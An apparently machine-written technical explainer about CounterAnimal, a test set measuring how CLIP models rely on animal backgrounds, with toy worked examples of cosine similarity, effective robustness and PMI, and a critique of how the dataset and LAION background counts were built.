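# Test sets for the animal–background correlations that CLIP learns from web data

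## CLIP, background shortcuts and how they are measured

CLIP (Contrastive Language–Image Pre-training) is a method, published by OpenAI in 2021, for training a model on images and the text that accompanies them on the web. Models trained this way are also called CLIP. Much of the method's appeal was that a CLIP model can name the animal in a photograph without having been trained on photographs labelled for that purpose. However, its accuracy can also depend on the background. In *A Sober Look at the Robustness of CLIPs to Spurious Features*, Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024) tested one CLIP model on photographs of polar bears. It named 97.62% of them correctly when the bear was on snow and 70.91% when it was on grass.

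Those photographs come from CounterAnimal, a test set with two groups of pictures for each of 45 animals. The easy group shows the animal on a background where a CLIP model did well, and the hard group shows it on a background where the model did worse. Interpreting a gap like the polar bear's requires knowing how the model assigns a name to a picture.

### Training on images and captions

Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021), in *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, trained the first CLIP models on 400 million image–text pairs from the web. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained any of 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each word or phrase.

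A CLIP model has two parts. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector, which is a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. At each training step the model receives a batch of 32,768 pairs and compares every image in the batch with every caption. Training then adjusts both encoders so that similarity rises for the true pairs and falls for the false ones, of which there are about a billion per batch. The measure of similarity is the cosine of the angle between two vectors:

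cos(u, v) = (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

Here u · v is the sum of the products of matching numbers, and |u| is the length of u. The cosine is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they stand at right angles. For image i, training lowers the quantity

−log [ exp(cos(image i, caption i) / τ) / Σₖ exp(cos(image i, caption k) / τ) ]

where the sum runs over all captions in the batch. The temperature τ is a number that training also sets; a small τ magnifies small differences in cosine. A second term does the same from the other side, comparing one caption with all the images, and the loss is the average of the two.

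OpenAI released its CLIP models but kept the 400 million training pairs private, so outside researchers cannot count how many of the polar bear images show snow. Researchers who want to inspect the data use LAION instead, a family of public collections. Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues (2022) built the largest, LAION-5B, from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. They paired each image with its alt-text, the description a page supplies in case the image cannot be displayed. They then used OpenAI's CLIP to score the pairs and discarded every English pair with a cosine similarity below 0.28. The filtering removed around 90% of some 50 billion candidates and left 5.85 billion, of which 2.32 billion have English text (LAION-2B). An earlier release, LAION-400M, is the same size as OpenAI's set, and CLIP models trained on it match or come close to OpenAI's in accuracy.

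The filter could also have strengthened the correlation between animals and backgrounds. If OpenAI's model scored photos of polar bears on grass as weaker matches for their captions than photos of polar bears on snow, the cut-off would have removed a larger share of the grass photos, and polar bears would appear on snow more often in LAION than on the web it came from.

### Naming an animal without labelled examples

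Once trained, the model can score how well any text fits any image. For zero-shot classification, one writes each candidate label as a caption, such as "A photo of a polar bear.", encodes the captions and the photograph, and picks the label whose vector has the highest cosine similarity to the image's vector. Web text is rarely a single word, and Radford and colleagues gained 1.3 points of accuracy by using the full sentence instead of the bare label on ImageNet, the standard collection of labelled photographs in 1,000 classes. With a larger set of captions per class, their best model reached 76.2%, matching the original ResNet-50, an image classifier trained on ImageNet's 1.28 million labelled training photographs.

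As a toy example of this rule, suppose that vectors had only three numbers, standing for a bear-like shape, white fur and snow. (Real vectors have hundreds of numbers, none with such a clear meaning.) A photograph of a polar bear on snow gets the vector (2, 1, 1). The candidate labels are "polar bear" with (2, 1, 2), "brown bear" with (1, 0, 0) and "Arctic fox" with (0, 1, 1). For "polar bear", the products sum to 2×2 + 1×1 + 1×2 = 7. The two vectors have lengths of about 2.45 and 3, so the cosine is 7 / (2.45 × 3), or about 0.95. The cosine is 0.82 for "brown bear" and 0.58 for "Arctic fox", so the predicted label is "polar bear". Dividing by τ and converting the scores to probabilities changes the size of the winner's lead but doesn't change which label wins.

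### How snow becomes part of "polar bear"

In the toy example, the text vector for "polar bear" has a 2 in the place for snow, although snow is not part of the animal. Training can produce this value if captions that contain "polar bear" mostly accompany snowy pictures, because snow is then a good clue to which caption belongs to which image. The loss falls whenever the true caption's score rises relative to the scores of the other 32,767 captions, most of which will have nothing to do with snow. A rise due to snow lowers the loss as much as an equal rise due to the bear. Both encoders can therefore learn to represent snow and the name "polar bear" so that snow alone raises the match between them.

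Now move the same bear to grass, so that the third number of its vector drops to zero.

| Candidate label | Text vector | Bear on snow (2, 1, 1) | Bear on grass (2, 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| polar bear | (2, 1, 2) | **0.95** | 0.75 |
| brown bear | (1, 0, 0) | 0.82 | **0.89** |
| Arctic fox | (0, 1, 1) | 0.58 | 0.32 |

The answer changes to "brown bear" although the bear is the same. If the text vector for "polar bear" had been (2, 1, 0), with no snow component, the model would have been right both times, with cosines of 0.91 and 1.00.

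A spurious feature is one that goes with a class in the training data but does not define it, such as snow in photos of polar bears. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Multi-modal Models during Fine-tuning*, Yang, Nushi and colleagues (2023) looked for such features by comparing a model's accuracy on images with and without a given attribute. They found that a CLIP model recognised baby pacifiers less well when there was no baby in the picture. An accuracy gap does not prove that the attribute is spurious. A model may also do worse on taxis that are not yellow, and yellow is arguably part of the idea of a taxi, so Yang and colleagues leave that judgement to a person. Backgrounds are easier to judge because an animal's species does not depend on where it is photographed.

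Classifiers trained on ImageNet can learn background shortcuts too. They learn from photographs that people have sorted into a fixed list of 1,000 classes. Like CLIP, such a classifier has an image encoder, but instead of a text encoder it has one vector of weights per class, fitted to the labelled examples. It cannot name anything outside the list, whereas a CLIP user can type in a new label. If ImageNet's polar bears are mostly on snow, the weights for that class can come to reflect snow, as the text vector above did. The classifier picks up these correlations from about 1,300 sorted photographs per class, while CLIP picks them up from whatever images appear with a name on the web.

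### Accuracy drop and effective robustness

The simplest measure of reliance on backgrounds is the accuracy drop, which is accuracy on the easy group minus accuracy on the hard group, in percentage points. For the polar bears above, it is 97.62 − 70.91 = 26.71. Wang and colleagues compute the drop for each animal separately and average over the 45 animals, so an animal with few photographs counts as much as one with many. The drop reflects the background alone only if the two groups are otherwise equally hard to recognise.

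Comparing drops between models brings a further difficulty, because a drop depends on how accurate the model was to begin with. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, proposed a measure that takes this into account. They evaluated 204 ImageNet models on standard test images and on harder ones, and found that on several of the harder sets the first accuracy predicts the second very well, provided that one plots both on the logit scale, logit(x) = ln(x / (1 − x)). On that scale the ordinary models fall close to a straight line. Effective robustness is the distance of a model above or below the line, converted back to percentage points:

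effective robustness = accuracy on the harder set − β(accuracy on the easier set)

where β is the accuracy that the line predicts. A model on the line has an effective robustness of zero, however large its drop.

An invented example shows why the two measures can disagree. The line is logit(β) = logit(x) − 1, and two models each lose 18 points.

| | Easier set | Harder set | Accuracy drop | Line predicts | Effective robustness |
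|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 70% | 52% | 18 | 46.2% | +5.8 |
| Model B | 90% | 72% | 18 | 76.8% | −4.8 |

An ordinary model would have lost about 24 points starting from 70%, but only 13 starting from 90%, so A did better than expected and B did worse, even though B is more accurate on both sets. Comparing a weak CLIP model with a strong ImageNet-trained one by their drops alone has the same problem, because it ignores how much each model's accuracy was expected to drop given where it started.

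Effective robustness also has a weakness, because the fitted line depends on the choice of models and the choice of easier test set.

### Tests built around ImageNet

CLIP's reputation for robustness rests largely on this measure. Radford and colleagues tested their models on seven harder sets that Taori and colleagues had used, with ImageNet as the easier one. Every zero-shot CLIP model had much higher effective robustness than the ImageNet-trained models, and the gap between ImageNet accuracy and accuracy on the harder sets shrank by up to 75%. Radford and colleagues reasoned that a model not trained on ImageNet should not be able to exploit patterns that hold only there. Consistent with this, when they fitted a classifier to ImageNet's labelled photographs on top of CLIP's image vectors, ImageNet accuracy rose by 9.2 points while average accuracy on the harder sets fell slightly.

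"Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision", the paper that introduced CLIP, cautions in a footnote that a zero-shot model can still exploit spurious correlations that its training data share with the test. This is important for backgrounds. If the web and the test photographs both show polar bears on snow, a model that relies on the snow gives right answers and the test cannot reveal the shortcut.

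Shi, Carlini and colleagues (2023) then questioned this comparison in *Effective Robustness against Natural Distribution Shifts for Models with Different Training Data*. They trained CLIP models on YFCC, a collection of captioned photographs from Flickr. These models looked more robust than ImageNet-trained ones when ImageNet was the easier set, but the order mostly reversed when held-out YFCC images were used instead. Models scored lower on an easier set that differed from their training data, which lowered their predicted accuracy on the harder set and made them look more robust. Shi and colleagues therefore predicted accuracy on the harder set from both easier sets at once, fitting a plane instead of a line. The CLIP models they trained on 15 million LAION pairs averaged 5.96 points of effective robustness by the old method and zero by the new one. This removes CLIP's apparent advantage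 on four ImageNet-style test sets, but it does not show that CLIP is worse, and none of the four isolates the backgrounds of animals.

How the test photographs were chosen also matters. ImageNet-A is the clearest case of a test set designed around ImageNet models. It contains labelled photographs from Flickr, iNaturalist and other sites that a ResNet-50 got wrong. Taori and colleagues found an effect of this selection in their results. Models less accurate than the ResNet-50 on ImageNet score near chance on ImageNet-A, and scores rise steeply among models more accurate than it. The other usual sets are designed around ImageNet models in a looser sense. ImageNet-V2 repeats ImageNet's original collection procedure with new photographs. ImageNet-Sketch and ImageNet-R keep ImageNet's classes but change the style of the picture, and ObjectNet varies the scene, but around household objects. None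 of these sets was selected by what a web-trained model gets wrong.

Wang and colleagues argue for a new test set because tests aimed at the weaknesses of ImageNet-trained models may miss the shortcuts in web data, and because CLIP's training data may include pictures much like those in the tests. The older sets are still in regular use. Both *What Drives Test-Time Adaptation for CLIP?* (2026) and *Bridging CLIP with DINO* (2026) evaluate CLIP on ImageNet-A, ImageNet-V2, ImageNet-R and ImageNet-Sketch. There is also some direct evidence that CLIP and supervised models learn different shortcuts. Yang and colleagues report that CLIP had not learned the link between gender and hair colour in CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, although this link is a standard example in research on supervised models.

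Choosing a test set by a CLIP model's errors addresses the complaint about the older test sets. But the new set may be hard on CLIP because it was selected that way, just as ImageNet-A is hard on a ResNet-50. This makes it harder to tell whether CLIP relies on backgrounds more or less than ImageNet-trained models do.

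## How the CounterAnimal photographs were chosen

To find polar bears away from snow, Wang and colleagues collected wildlife photographs from a source other than LAION and sorted them by background. They used a model only in the last of the procedure's four steps, when they decided which backgrounds to compare based on the errors of one LAION-trained CLIP model.

### Collecting and sorting

The photographs come from iNaturalist, a website where people post sightings of wild animals and plants. Wang and colleagues searched it for the animal names among ImageNet's 1,000 classes and took the latest 300 to 800 photographs for each name. Using ImageNet's class names means the photographs can also be used to test classifiers trained on ImageNet. Choosing recent photographs helps avoid overlap with LAION-400M, since any posted after that dataset's release cannot be in it.

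The choice of site narrows the range of animals. Dog breeds make up more than a tenth of ImageNet (Kisel, Volkov and colleagues, *Flaws of ImageNet, Computer Vision's Favorite Dataset*, 2024), but CounterAnimal contains none of them.

In the second step, the team went through the photographs by hand and removed any that showed the wrong animal, were severely damaged, contained several kinds of object, or had an animal too small or too far from the centre to be the main subject. If a picture contains several kinds of object, a model can correctly name one of them and still be marked wrong. Kisel and colleagues estimate that 15% to 21% of ImageNet's validation images show objects from more than one class.

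Removing photographs in which the animal looks small is harder to judge. When the animal fills only a corner of the frame, the image encoder receives mostly background, so a shortcut may matter most in these pictures. CounterAnimal could therefore understate how much backgrounds affect CLIP on ordinary snapshots. But if these photographs had stayed in, one group might have been harder just because its animals were further away. The cleaning reduces that problem but doesn't eliminate it, since a pelican in flight can pass the check and still look smaller than one on the water.

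In the third step, team members gave each remaining photograph a background label from a short list: ground, water, earth, sand, snow, grass, human, sky, road, rock, shrub, indoor, tree or outdoor. ("Human" includes animals that someone is holding.) Some of these labels overlap. Ground and earth are hard to tell apart, and Wang and colleagues call the black swan's hard background "earth" in one table and "ground" in another. A scorpion labelled "outdoor" could be on sand or rock.

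The CounterAnimal paper acknowledges that the background labels overlap and describes an attempt to keep them distinct within each animal. They only need to be distinct there, because the test never compares a swan on earth with a snake on ground. Careless labelling within one animal would mostly mix the two groups and shrink the gap between them, so it is unlikely to have produced large gaps.

### Selection by a CLIP model's errors

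The selecting model is a CLIP model trained on LAION-400M. Its image encoder is a ViT-B/32, a fairly small vision transformer that processes a picture as patches of 32 by 32 pixels. For every photograph, the model chose among 1,000 captions of the form "A photo of [label].", one for each ImageNet class. Write acc(a, b) for the percentage of photographs of animal a on background b that it named correctly. The rule is then:

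keep animal a if max_b acc(a, b) − min_b acc(a, b) > 5 percentage points

The easy group contains photographs of the animal on the background with the highest accuracy, and the hard group contains those on the background with the lowest. CounterAnimal omits photographs of the animal on any other background.

For the polar bear, the best background was snow and the worst was grass. The accuracies that Wang and colleagues list for five CLIP models are all consistent with 126 photographs on snow and 110 on grass. If those counts are right, the model used for selection correctly identified 123 of the bears on snow (97.62%) and 78 of those on grass (70.91%). The difference of 26.71 points is well above the 5-point threshold, so the polar bear stayed in the dataset.

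The finished set has 45 animals. The easy groups contain 7,174 photographs, an average of 159 per animal, and the hard groups contain 5,926, an average of 132. The table gives the selecting model's accuracy on some of the animals.

| Animal | Easy background | Accuracy | Hard background | Accuracy | Drop, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Water snake | water | 68.87% | ground | 1.23% | 68 |
| Vulture | sky | 87.76% | tree | 41.84% | 46 |
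| Arctic fox | snow | 67.48% | grass | 26.05% | 41 |
| Polar bear | snow | 97.62% | grass | 70.91% | 27 |
| Scorpion | indoor | 29.11% | outdoor | 4.17% | 25 |
| Jaguar | water | 33.85% | tree | 13.72% | 20 |
| Mink | grass | 18.18% | water | 0.00% | 18 |
| King snake | earth | 32.46% | grass | 22.45% | 10 |

A threshold of 5 points is lenient for groups of this size. If a model recognised an animal 70% of the time on each of two backgrounds, its measured accuracies on 159 photographs of one and 132 of the other would still differ by more than 5 points about one time in three. Picking the best and worst of several backgrounds makes such a gap even more likely. Wang and colleagues give no error bars, reasoning that they ran fixed models on the complete dataset, but the photographs are a sample too. In practice the threshold does little harm, because the selecting model's accuracy drops by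 at least 10 points for every animal in the set. Chance could explain a good part of the 10-point drop for the king snake, though not the 27-point drop for the polar bear.

The drop in accuracy from the easy photographs to the hard ones cannot exceed the accuracy on the easy ones. This limits the drop for the mink, which the selecting model rarely recognises against any background. The model gets fewer than half of the easy photographs right for nine of the 45 animals. A small drop for one of these could mean that the background has little influence, or that accuracy on the easy photographs was already low.

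### Candidate labels and averages

Wang and colleagues call the standard test "1 vs. 1000", because the model picks one name out of ImageNet's 1,000. They also use a 20-name version, "1 vs. 20", for models such as MiniGPT-4 and LLaVA, which connect a CLIP-style image encoder to a large language model. They ask these models "What is the main object in the image?" and take the class name with the highest probability as the prediction. For the 13,100 photographs, this would require scoring 13.1 million answers per model with 1,000 names, compared with 262,000 with 20.

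Each animal has its own list of 20 names, the ones whose text vectors have the highest average cosine similarity to its photographs, as computed with the selecting model. Shortening the list from 1,000 names to 20 barely changes that model's drop, which goes from 30.18 points to 31.02, so most of its wrong answers come from a small set of similar names. Another model's most common wrong answers may not be on the list, which would make the short test easier for that model.

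Each group's overall accuracy, like the overall drop, is averaged over animals, which is called a class-balanced average. Pooling all the photographs and counting the share of correct answers can create a drop even when backgrounds have no effect. Suppose a model recognises lions 90% of the time and minks 50% of the time, wherever they are. If the easy group has 150 lions and 50 minks and the hard group has 50 lions and 150 minks, pooled accuracy falls from 80% to 60%, while the balanced average is 70% for both groups. On the real data, pooling raises the selecting model's drop from 30.18 to 35.08 points, so the balanced figure is also the more conservative estimate.

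### Other differences between the groups

For some animals, the easy and hard photographs differ in more than the background. Arctic foxes and ptarmigans are white in winter and mostly brown or grey in summer. Snow is the easy background for both and grass the hard one, so the hard photographs will tend to show an animal of a different colour. ImageNet's full label for the fox also includes "white fox", which describes only the winter coat. Polar bears are a much better test case because they stay white all year.

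Pose changes with the background too. For flamingos and pelicans, the easy background is water and the hard one is sky, so the comparison is largely between standing or swimming birds and flying ones. *Concept Regions Matter* (Agarwal, Karanam and Gandhi, 2025) makes this objection about the flamingo. It also gives an example in which CLIP mistook a jaguar for a cheetah even though the prediction was based on the animal.

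Other classes, such as vulture, scorpion and centipede, cover many species. If people photograph different species in different settings, the gap between backgrounds may partly reflect differences between species.

In the list of pairs, grass is the easy background for 15 animals and the hard one for 11. Even among snakes, grass is easier than earth for garter snakes but harder for king snakes. Grass therefore does not simply make every animal harder to see, and its effect must depend on something specific to each animal. Trees are the hard background for ten animals and the easy one for only two, the sulphur-crested cockatoo and the cicada. Branches and leaves hide parts of an animal, which could account for some of the drop for lions, cheetahs and jaguars.

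The class names are a further complication, especially for CLIP, which has only the name to go on, whereas a classifier trained on ImageNet learns each class from its photographs. ImageNet took its names from WordNet, a database of English words, and some are dated or ambiguous. Kisel and colleagues note that "crane" names both a bird and a machine, which are separate classes. They also ran an open CLIP model on ImageNet's training images for "tiger cat", and it chose that name for 6.9% of them. It labelled 57.2% as tabby cats and 23.8% as tigers. Many of the images labelled as tigers did show tigers, so the mismatch is partly due to the photographs in the class.

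Wang and colleagues list the polar bear as "ice bear". If the caption used that name, the word "ice" could itself raise the match with a snowy picture, whatever the model has learned about where polar bears live. Several other names also contain a setting. The water ouzel and the water snake are easiest on water, the prairie chicken on grass and the Arctic fox on snow. The water snake also has the largest drop in accuracy in the set. The sea lion is an exception, since the selecting model did better on sand than in water, and the loggerhead turtle has a drop of 55 points from water to ground although its name contains no setting. Still, animals often get their names from their habitats, and these photographs cannot separate the effect of the word from the effect of the pictures that accompanied it in CLIP's training data.

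Testing CLIP with newer class names would help to show whether words in the old names contribute to the drops in accuracy. The list of class names for CLIP in JH-C-k's *clipL336_TTR / imagenet_classes.py*, a code file on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, has "polar bear" for "ice bear", "American dipper" for "water ouzel" and "prairie grouse" for "prairie chicken". If the dipper's drop persisted under its new name, the word "water" could not be the cause. However, the revised list also adds a setting by changing "whiptail" to "desert grassland whiptail lizard".

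The wording around the class name in the caption also affects the results. When Wang and colleagues averaged the text vectors of 80 different captions per class, the drop for the model used to select the photographs shrank from 30.18 to 23.46 points. They conclude that their selection was fitted more to the single caption they had used than to the particular model.

### From "common" and "counter" to "easy" and "hard"

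The dataset first appeared in March 2024 in *Do CLIPs Always Generalize Better than ImageNet Models?* (Wang, Lin and colleagues, 2024), an earlier version of the same paper. That version called the two groups "common" and "counter", and described them as animals on frequent backgrounds and animals on unusual but plausible ones. The November 2024 revision changed the title and renamed the groups "easy" and "hard", but kept the same animals, pairs of backgrounds and number of photographs.

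The new names are more accurate because the selection rule uses only the model's accuracy and never checks how common a background is. For the polar bear, both descriptions fit, since snow is both easy and typical. But the hard photographs also include a jaguar in a tree, a sea lion in the water and a mink by a stream, and none of these settings is unusual. The scorpion's pair looks backwards, with indoor photographs in the easy group and outdoor ones in the hard group. Perhaps scorpions indoors sit in plain view on a bare floor, or web pictures of scorpions are often taken indoors. Only counts of the training images could support the second explanation.

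### Finding attributes with an object detector

Yang and colleagues had also searched for spurious features through differences in accuracy, but without having people label each picture. They took a long list of object names from Visual Genome, a collection of annotated photographs, and searched for those objects with OWL-ViT, a detector that can look for any object named in text. For each object, they divided the images of a class into those that contain it and those that don't. The object's score is the difference in accuracy between the two groups.

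For ImageNet, they took the five highest-scoring attributes of each class, ranked them across all classes, and inspected the top of the list to decide which were spurious. They used the training images because the validation set has only 50 per class.

A CLIP model with a ResNet-50 image encoder had a score above 60 points for "baby" in pictures of baby pacifiers, and it often classified the pacifier as a water bottle when no baby was in the picture. The score was 45.2 points for a can in pictures of can openers and 8.37 points for a pencil in pictures of pencil sharpeners.

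The score has the same form as CounterAnimal's accuracy drop and the same risk that the two sets of pictures differ in other ways. For example, a pacifier in a baby's mouth is probably photographed from a different angle than one on a table. The methods differ mainly in where the candidates come from. Yang and colleagues could consider a large vocabulary of objects across all of ImageNet, whereas the CounterAnimal team had 14 background labels and had to apply them by hand.

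In the first version of their paper, Wang and colleagues object that a test set built with a detector can be no better than the detector. This is a fair point about OWL-ViT, which is built on an image–text model. If it detects water whenever a swan is present, photographs of swans without water are put in the wrong group. They add that correlations found this way concern particular classes or model types and may not reflect web data in general. CounterAnimal is open to a similar complaint, because its pairs were chosen using a single CLIP model.

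The detector-based method can miss scenery in particular, because Yang and colleagues removed from their vocabulary any object that was itself a class in the dataset, and ImageNet has classes for settings such as valleys and lakesides. If CLIP recognises a bird by the lake behind it, the method might therefore miss this, unless the detector labels the setting with another name, such as "water".

Sorting by hand avoids this problem but misses some correlations. CounterAnimal has no separate label for the bars of a zoo enclosure or the glare of a flash at night. If iNaturalist's users photograph an animal in only one kind of place, there is no second background to compare, however strongly CLIP associates the animal with that place. CounterAnimal also keeps an animal only if the ViT-B/32 model did worse on one background than on another, so it could entirely miss a shortcut that other CLIP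 models learned but this one did not.

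## Counts of backgrounds in LAION images and captions

If the selecting model did well on CounterAnimal's easy backgrounds because it had often seen the animals there, those backgrounds should be more common in web data. Wang and colleagues checked this by counting pictures in LAION-5B.

### The top 100 pictures for each animal

To count backgrounds in LAION, Wang and colleagues searched for each animal's name on Have I Been Trained, a website where artists can look for their own work in the dataset, and took the 100 closest matches. They discarded cartoons, irrelevant or corrupted pictures, and pictures with several different animals or an unclear background. Then they counted how many of the rest showed the animal's easy background and how many showed the hard one.

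The paper's text mentions 10 animals, but its results table covers 44, every animal in CounterAnimal except the common iguana. The easy background is more frequent for 36 of them. The hard one is more frequent for seven (brambling, scorpion, centipede, ptarmigan, Arctic fox, jaguar and beaver), and the mink has one picture of each. In total, 1,067 pictures have the easy background and 346 have the hard one. The table shows some of the counts next to the selecting model's accuracy drop.

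| Animal | Easy background | Pictures | Hard background | Pictures | Drop, rounded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| African hunting dog | grass | 78 | tree | 3 | 21 |
| Whiptail | earth | 58 | human | 2 | 57 |
| Polar bear | snow | 17 | grass | 1 | 27 |
| Water snake | water | 34 | ground | 29 | 68 |
| Flamingo | water | 1 | sky | 0 | 24 |
| Arctic fox | snow | 23 | grass | 26 | 41 |
| Brambling | grass | 9 | sky | 17 | 29 |
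| Jaguar | water | 0 | tree | 3 | 20 |

The vulture doesn't belong among the 36 animals. The table compares grass (9 pictures) with sky (1 picture), but the vulture's backgrounds in CounterAnimal are sky and tree. So sky, its easy background, turned up only once, and the table has no count for trees. The loggerhead turtle has a smaller mismatch, with grass in the table where the dataset has ground.

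Many of the counts are also very small. On average, only 32 of the 100 pictures per animal showed either background. Perhaps most results for "flamingo" were drawings and ornaments, and many of those for "jaguar" were cars. Of the 35 remaining animals with more easy pictures than hard ones, 23 have a difference that is statistically significant at the 5% level. None of the seven reversals is significant, so they are weak evidence against the hypothesis.

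The counts do not predict the size of the accuracy drops. The selecting model loses 29 points on average for the 23 animals with a clearly uneven split, and 28 points for the seven with a reversed one. The water snake has the largest drop in the dataset, although its two backgrounds are about equally frequent. The Arctic fox's nearly even count makes it more plausible that its change of coat causes much of the drop. The comparison is limited because every animal in CounterAnimal already has a drop of at least 10 points, which leaves less variation to explain. Counts for the animals that the selection rule rejected would help. If those animals were also mostly photographed on one background, frequency alone could not explain the drops in CounterAnimal.

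Discarding cartoons makes the counts cleaner but leaves out images that CLIP trains on. A drawing of a polar bear on an ice floe can teach the model to associate polar bears with ice just as well as a photograph can.

### A search ranking made by CLIP

The 100 pictures are also not a random sample, which is a more serious problem. According to its own description, the site *Have I Been Trained?* searches LAION through indices computed with CLIP models from OpenAI and LAION. LAION's own public search also ranked pictures with CLIP. LAION's *CLIP-RETRIEVAL UPDATE* (2023) announced an index of LAION-5B for a CLIP model with a ViT-H-14 image encoder.

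Such a search reverses zero-shot classification by encoding the animal's name and returning the pictures whose vectors are most similar to the name's vector. In the toy example, the polar bear on snow matched its name better than the same bear on grass. If a collection contained 10,000 pictures of each kind, the top 100 results from that model could all show bears on snow. The count of 17 to 1 could therefore come partly from a background shortcut in the search model, which is what the count is supposed to explain.

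The count still has some value, since the search model must have learned the shortcut somewhere, and an imbalance in web data is the most likely source. But the count can't show how strong the imbalance is. This matters for Wang and colleagues' explanation, because their theorem about CLIP learning backgrounds assumes an almost perfect correlation.

Parent, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *SPELUNKA*, treat this distortion as something to measure. They compare how often a feature appears among a model's top-ranked pictures with how often it appears in the whole collection:

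Δ = (share of top-ranked pictures with the feature) − (share of all pictures with the feature)

When they searched a collection of face photographs for "person" with a CLIP model, serious expressions were 6.1 points more common among the top results than in the collection. In a second collection the difference was 6.3 points, which suggests that it comes from the model. For the polar bear, Wang and colleagues counted only top-ranked pictures, so there is no way to calculate Δ. Drawing pictures at random from all those whose captions contain "polar bear" would avoid the problem, because a CLIP model would then have no part in choosing them. (It would still have had a part in building LAION, through the filter that discarded poorly matched pairs.)

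### Counting words in captions

One can also find correlations from the captions alone, by recording which captions in the whole collection contain an animal's name and which contain a word for a background, such as "snow" or "snowy". The animal's name has to be removed from each caption before the search for background words, because otherwise every caption about a water snake would count as a mention of water.

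The number of captions with both words is not enough, since common words appear together often by accident. Pointwise mutual information (PMI) corrects for this:

PMI(a, b) = ln [ p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b)) ]

Here p(a) is the share of captions that name the animal, p(b) is the share that mention the background, and p(a, b) is the share that do both. PMI is zero if the two words appear together as often as they would by chance, positive if more often, and negative if less often.

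In an invented example, 4 million of 400 million captions (1%) contain "snow" and 8 million (2%) contain "grass". Polar bears and red foxes each appear in 20,000 captions. By chance, 200 of each animal's captions (1%) would mention snow and 400 (2%) would mention grass.

| Pair | Captions with both | Expected by chance | Ratio | PMI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| polar bear, snow | 3,000 | 200 | 15 | 2.71 |
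| polar bear, grass | 100 | 400 | 0.25 | −1.39 |
| red fox, snow | 400 | 200 | 2 | 0.69 |
| red fox, grass | 600 | 400 | 1.5 | 0.41 |

More captions describe a fox on grass than on snow, but snow has the higher PMI with the fox because grass is common in captions of all kinds. PMI is closer than raw counts to what CLIP's training rewards, since a background found with many animals is little help in telling the true caption from the others in the batch. The hand counts from LAION-5B are not corrected for how common each background is. Grass appears in 78 of the 100 pictures for the African hunting dog, but it is also the easy background for the hyena and the cheetah, so it does little to distinguish the three.

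PMI is unreliable for rare pairs. If chance predicts 0.1 captions with both words and one caption has both, the PMI is ln 10, or 2.3, almost as high as for polar bears and snow in the table. *Using Web Co-occurrence Statistics for Improving Image Categorization* (2013), an early attempt to improve image labelling with PMI from web text, kept only pairs that appeared together at least a million times in a few billion documents. A threshold like that would leave no pairs for an uncommon animal, so a minimum expected count would be a better rule.

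### Backgrounds that captions leave out

Captions are a poor record of what a picture shows. A shop selling a print of a polar bear on the ice may well caption it only "polar bear print". *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text* (2023) reports another problem in LAION-2B, where about 15% of caption words repeat writing visible in the picture. Among pictures that contain writing, around 60% have captions that repeat at least one word of it.

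People are also probably more likely to mention an unexpected background, such as grass behind a polar bear, than an expected one, such as snow. Suppose that 900 pictures show the bear on snow and 100 show it on grass, and that captions mention the snow 10% of the time and the grass 50% of the time. Snow would then appear in 90 captions and grass in 50, although the true ratio is nine to one. If people favored unexpected backgrounds more strongly, grass could even appear in more captions than snow.

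The PMI that matters most is between a word in the caption and a background in the image, because CLIP can learn the shortcut from snowy pictures whose captions never mention snow. To measure it, a person or program would tag the backgrounds in a random sample of pictures whose captions name the animal, do the same for a random sample of the whole collection to find how common each background is, and then apply the same formula.

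An automatic tagger makes mistakes, but they need not ruin the result. Parent and colleagues let a captioning model describe each picture and extract the features from its descriptions. They prove that, on average,

observed difference = (α − β) × true difference

where α is the rate at which the tagger reports a feature that is present and β is the rate at which it reports one that is absent. With α = 0.9 and β = 0.1, a true difference of 40 points between two sets of pictures shrinks to 32 but keeps its direction.

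The proof assumes that α and β are the same in both sets. This is reasonable when both contain the same kind of subject, as in their experiments, but less so when comparing polar bears with other animals. A captioning model that associates polar bears with snow might report snow for a bear on pale gravel, and the correlation would then partly come from the tagger. For a limited number of animals, people could tag the pictures instead. A random sample of 400 pictures is enough to estimate the share with snow to within about 5 percentage points.

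Duplicates complicate both kinds of count. *On the De-duplication of LAION-2B* (2023) found roughly 700 million duplicated images in LAION-2B, so a single stock photograph of a polar bear may appear many times. Removing the copies would make the counts better reflect how people photograph the animal. However, a count meant to explain the behaviour of a CLIP model trained on LAION should include them, because the model is trained on every copy.

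### Co-occurrence and CLIP's accuracy

There seems to be no published test set of animal–background pairs chosen from LAION captions. The closest are GenPairs and ImageNet-Paste, two sets of images showing pairs of concepts. Qu and Xie (2025), in *Impact of Pretraining Word Co-occurrence on Compositional Generalization in Multimodal Models*, built both using pointwise mutual information (PMI) between words in LAION-400M captions. They reduced each word to its dictionary form and kept the 21,718 words that appeared more than 10,000 times. Their PMI formula divides by the number of distinct words instead of the number of captions, which shifts every PMI by the same amount and leaves correlations with PMI unchanged.

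Each GenPairs image started from the name of an ImageNet class paired with another word. A language model wrote a caption containing both, and an image generator drew the scene. The 200,000 pairs range from very common combinations to ones that never appear together in LAION-400M. The test used a ViT-B/32 CLIP model trained on LAION-400M, the same kind of model that selected the CounterAnimal photographs. Its accuracy rose with PMI, with a correlation of 0.97, and was 14 points higher for the top 5% of PMI values than for the bottom 5%. Such a high correlation must be between averages over many pictures, since a single answer is either right or wrong. The gap was only slightly smaller for larger models trained on the same data, falling from 14.8 points for the smallest model to 13.4 for the largest.

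PMI already accounts for how common each word is, so unfamiliar objects alone can't explain the result. Drawing quality could explain it if the generator is worse at drawing objects in unusual combinations. Qu and Xie found the generated pictures realistic even for unusual pairs, but ImageNet-Paste is a better check. For this test, they pasted a small picture of a second object at a random position on real ImageNet photographs, covering at most a tenth of each image. The correlation with PMI was weaker, at 0.75, but the gap was still 10 points. Since the photograph of the main object is the same each time, this is fairly direct evidence that CLIP's answer depends on whether the rest of the picture usually appears with the object's name.

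When Qu and Xie fine-tuned CLIP on pictures edited in this way, the gap fell to 1 point on new pictures of the same kind. But the correlation on GenPairs hardly changed, so fine-tuning had not made CLIP ignore unusual pairings in general.

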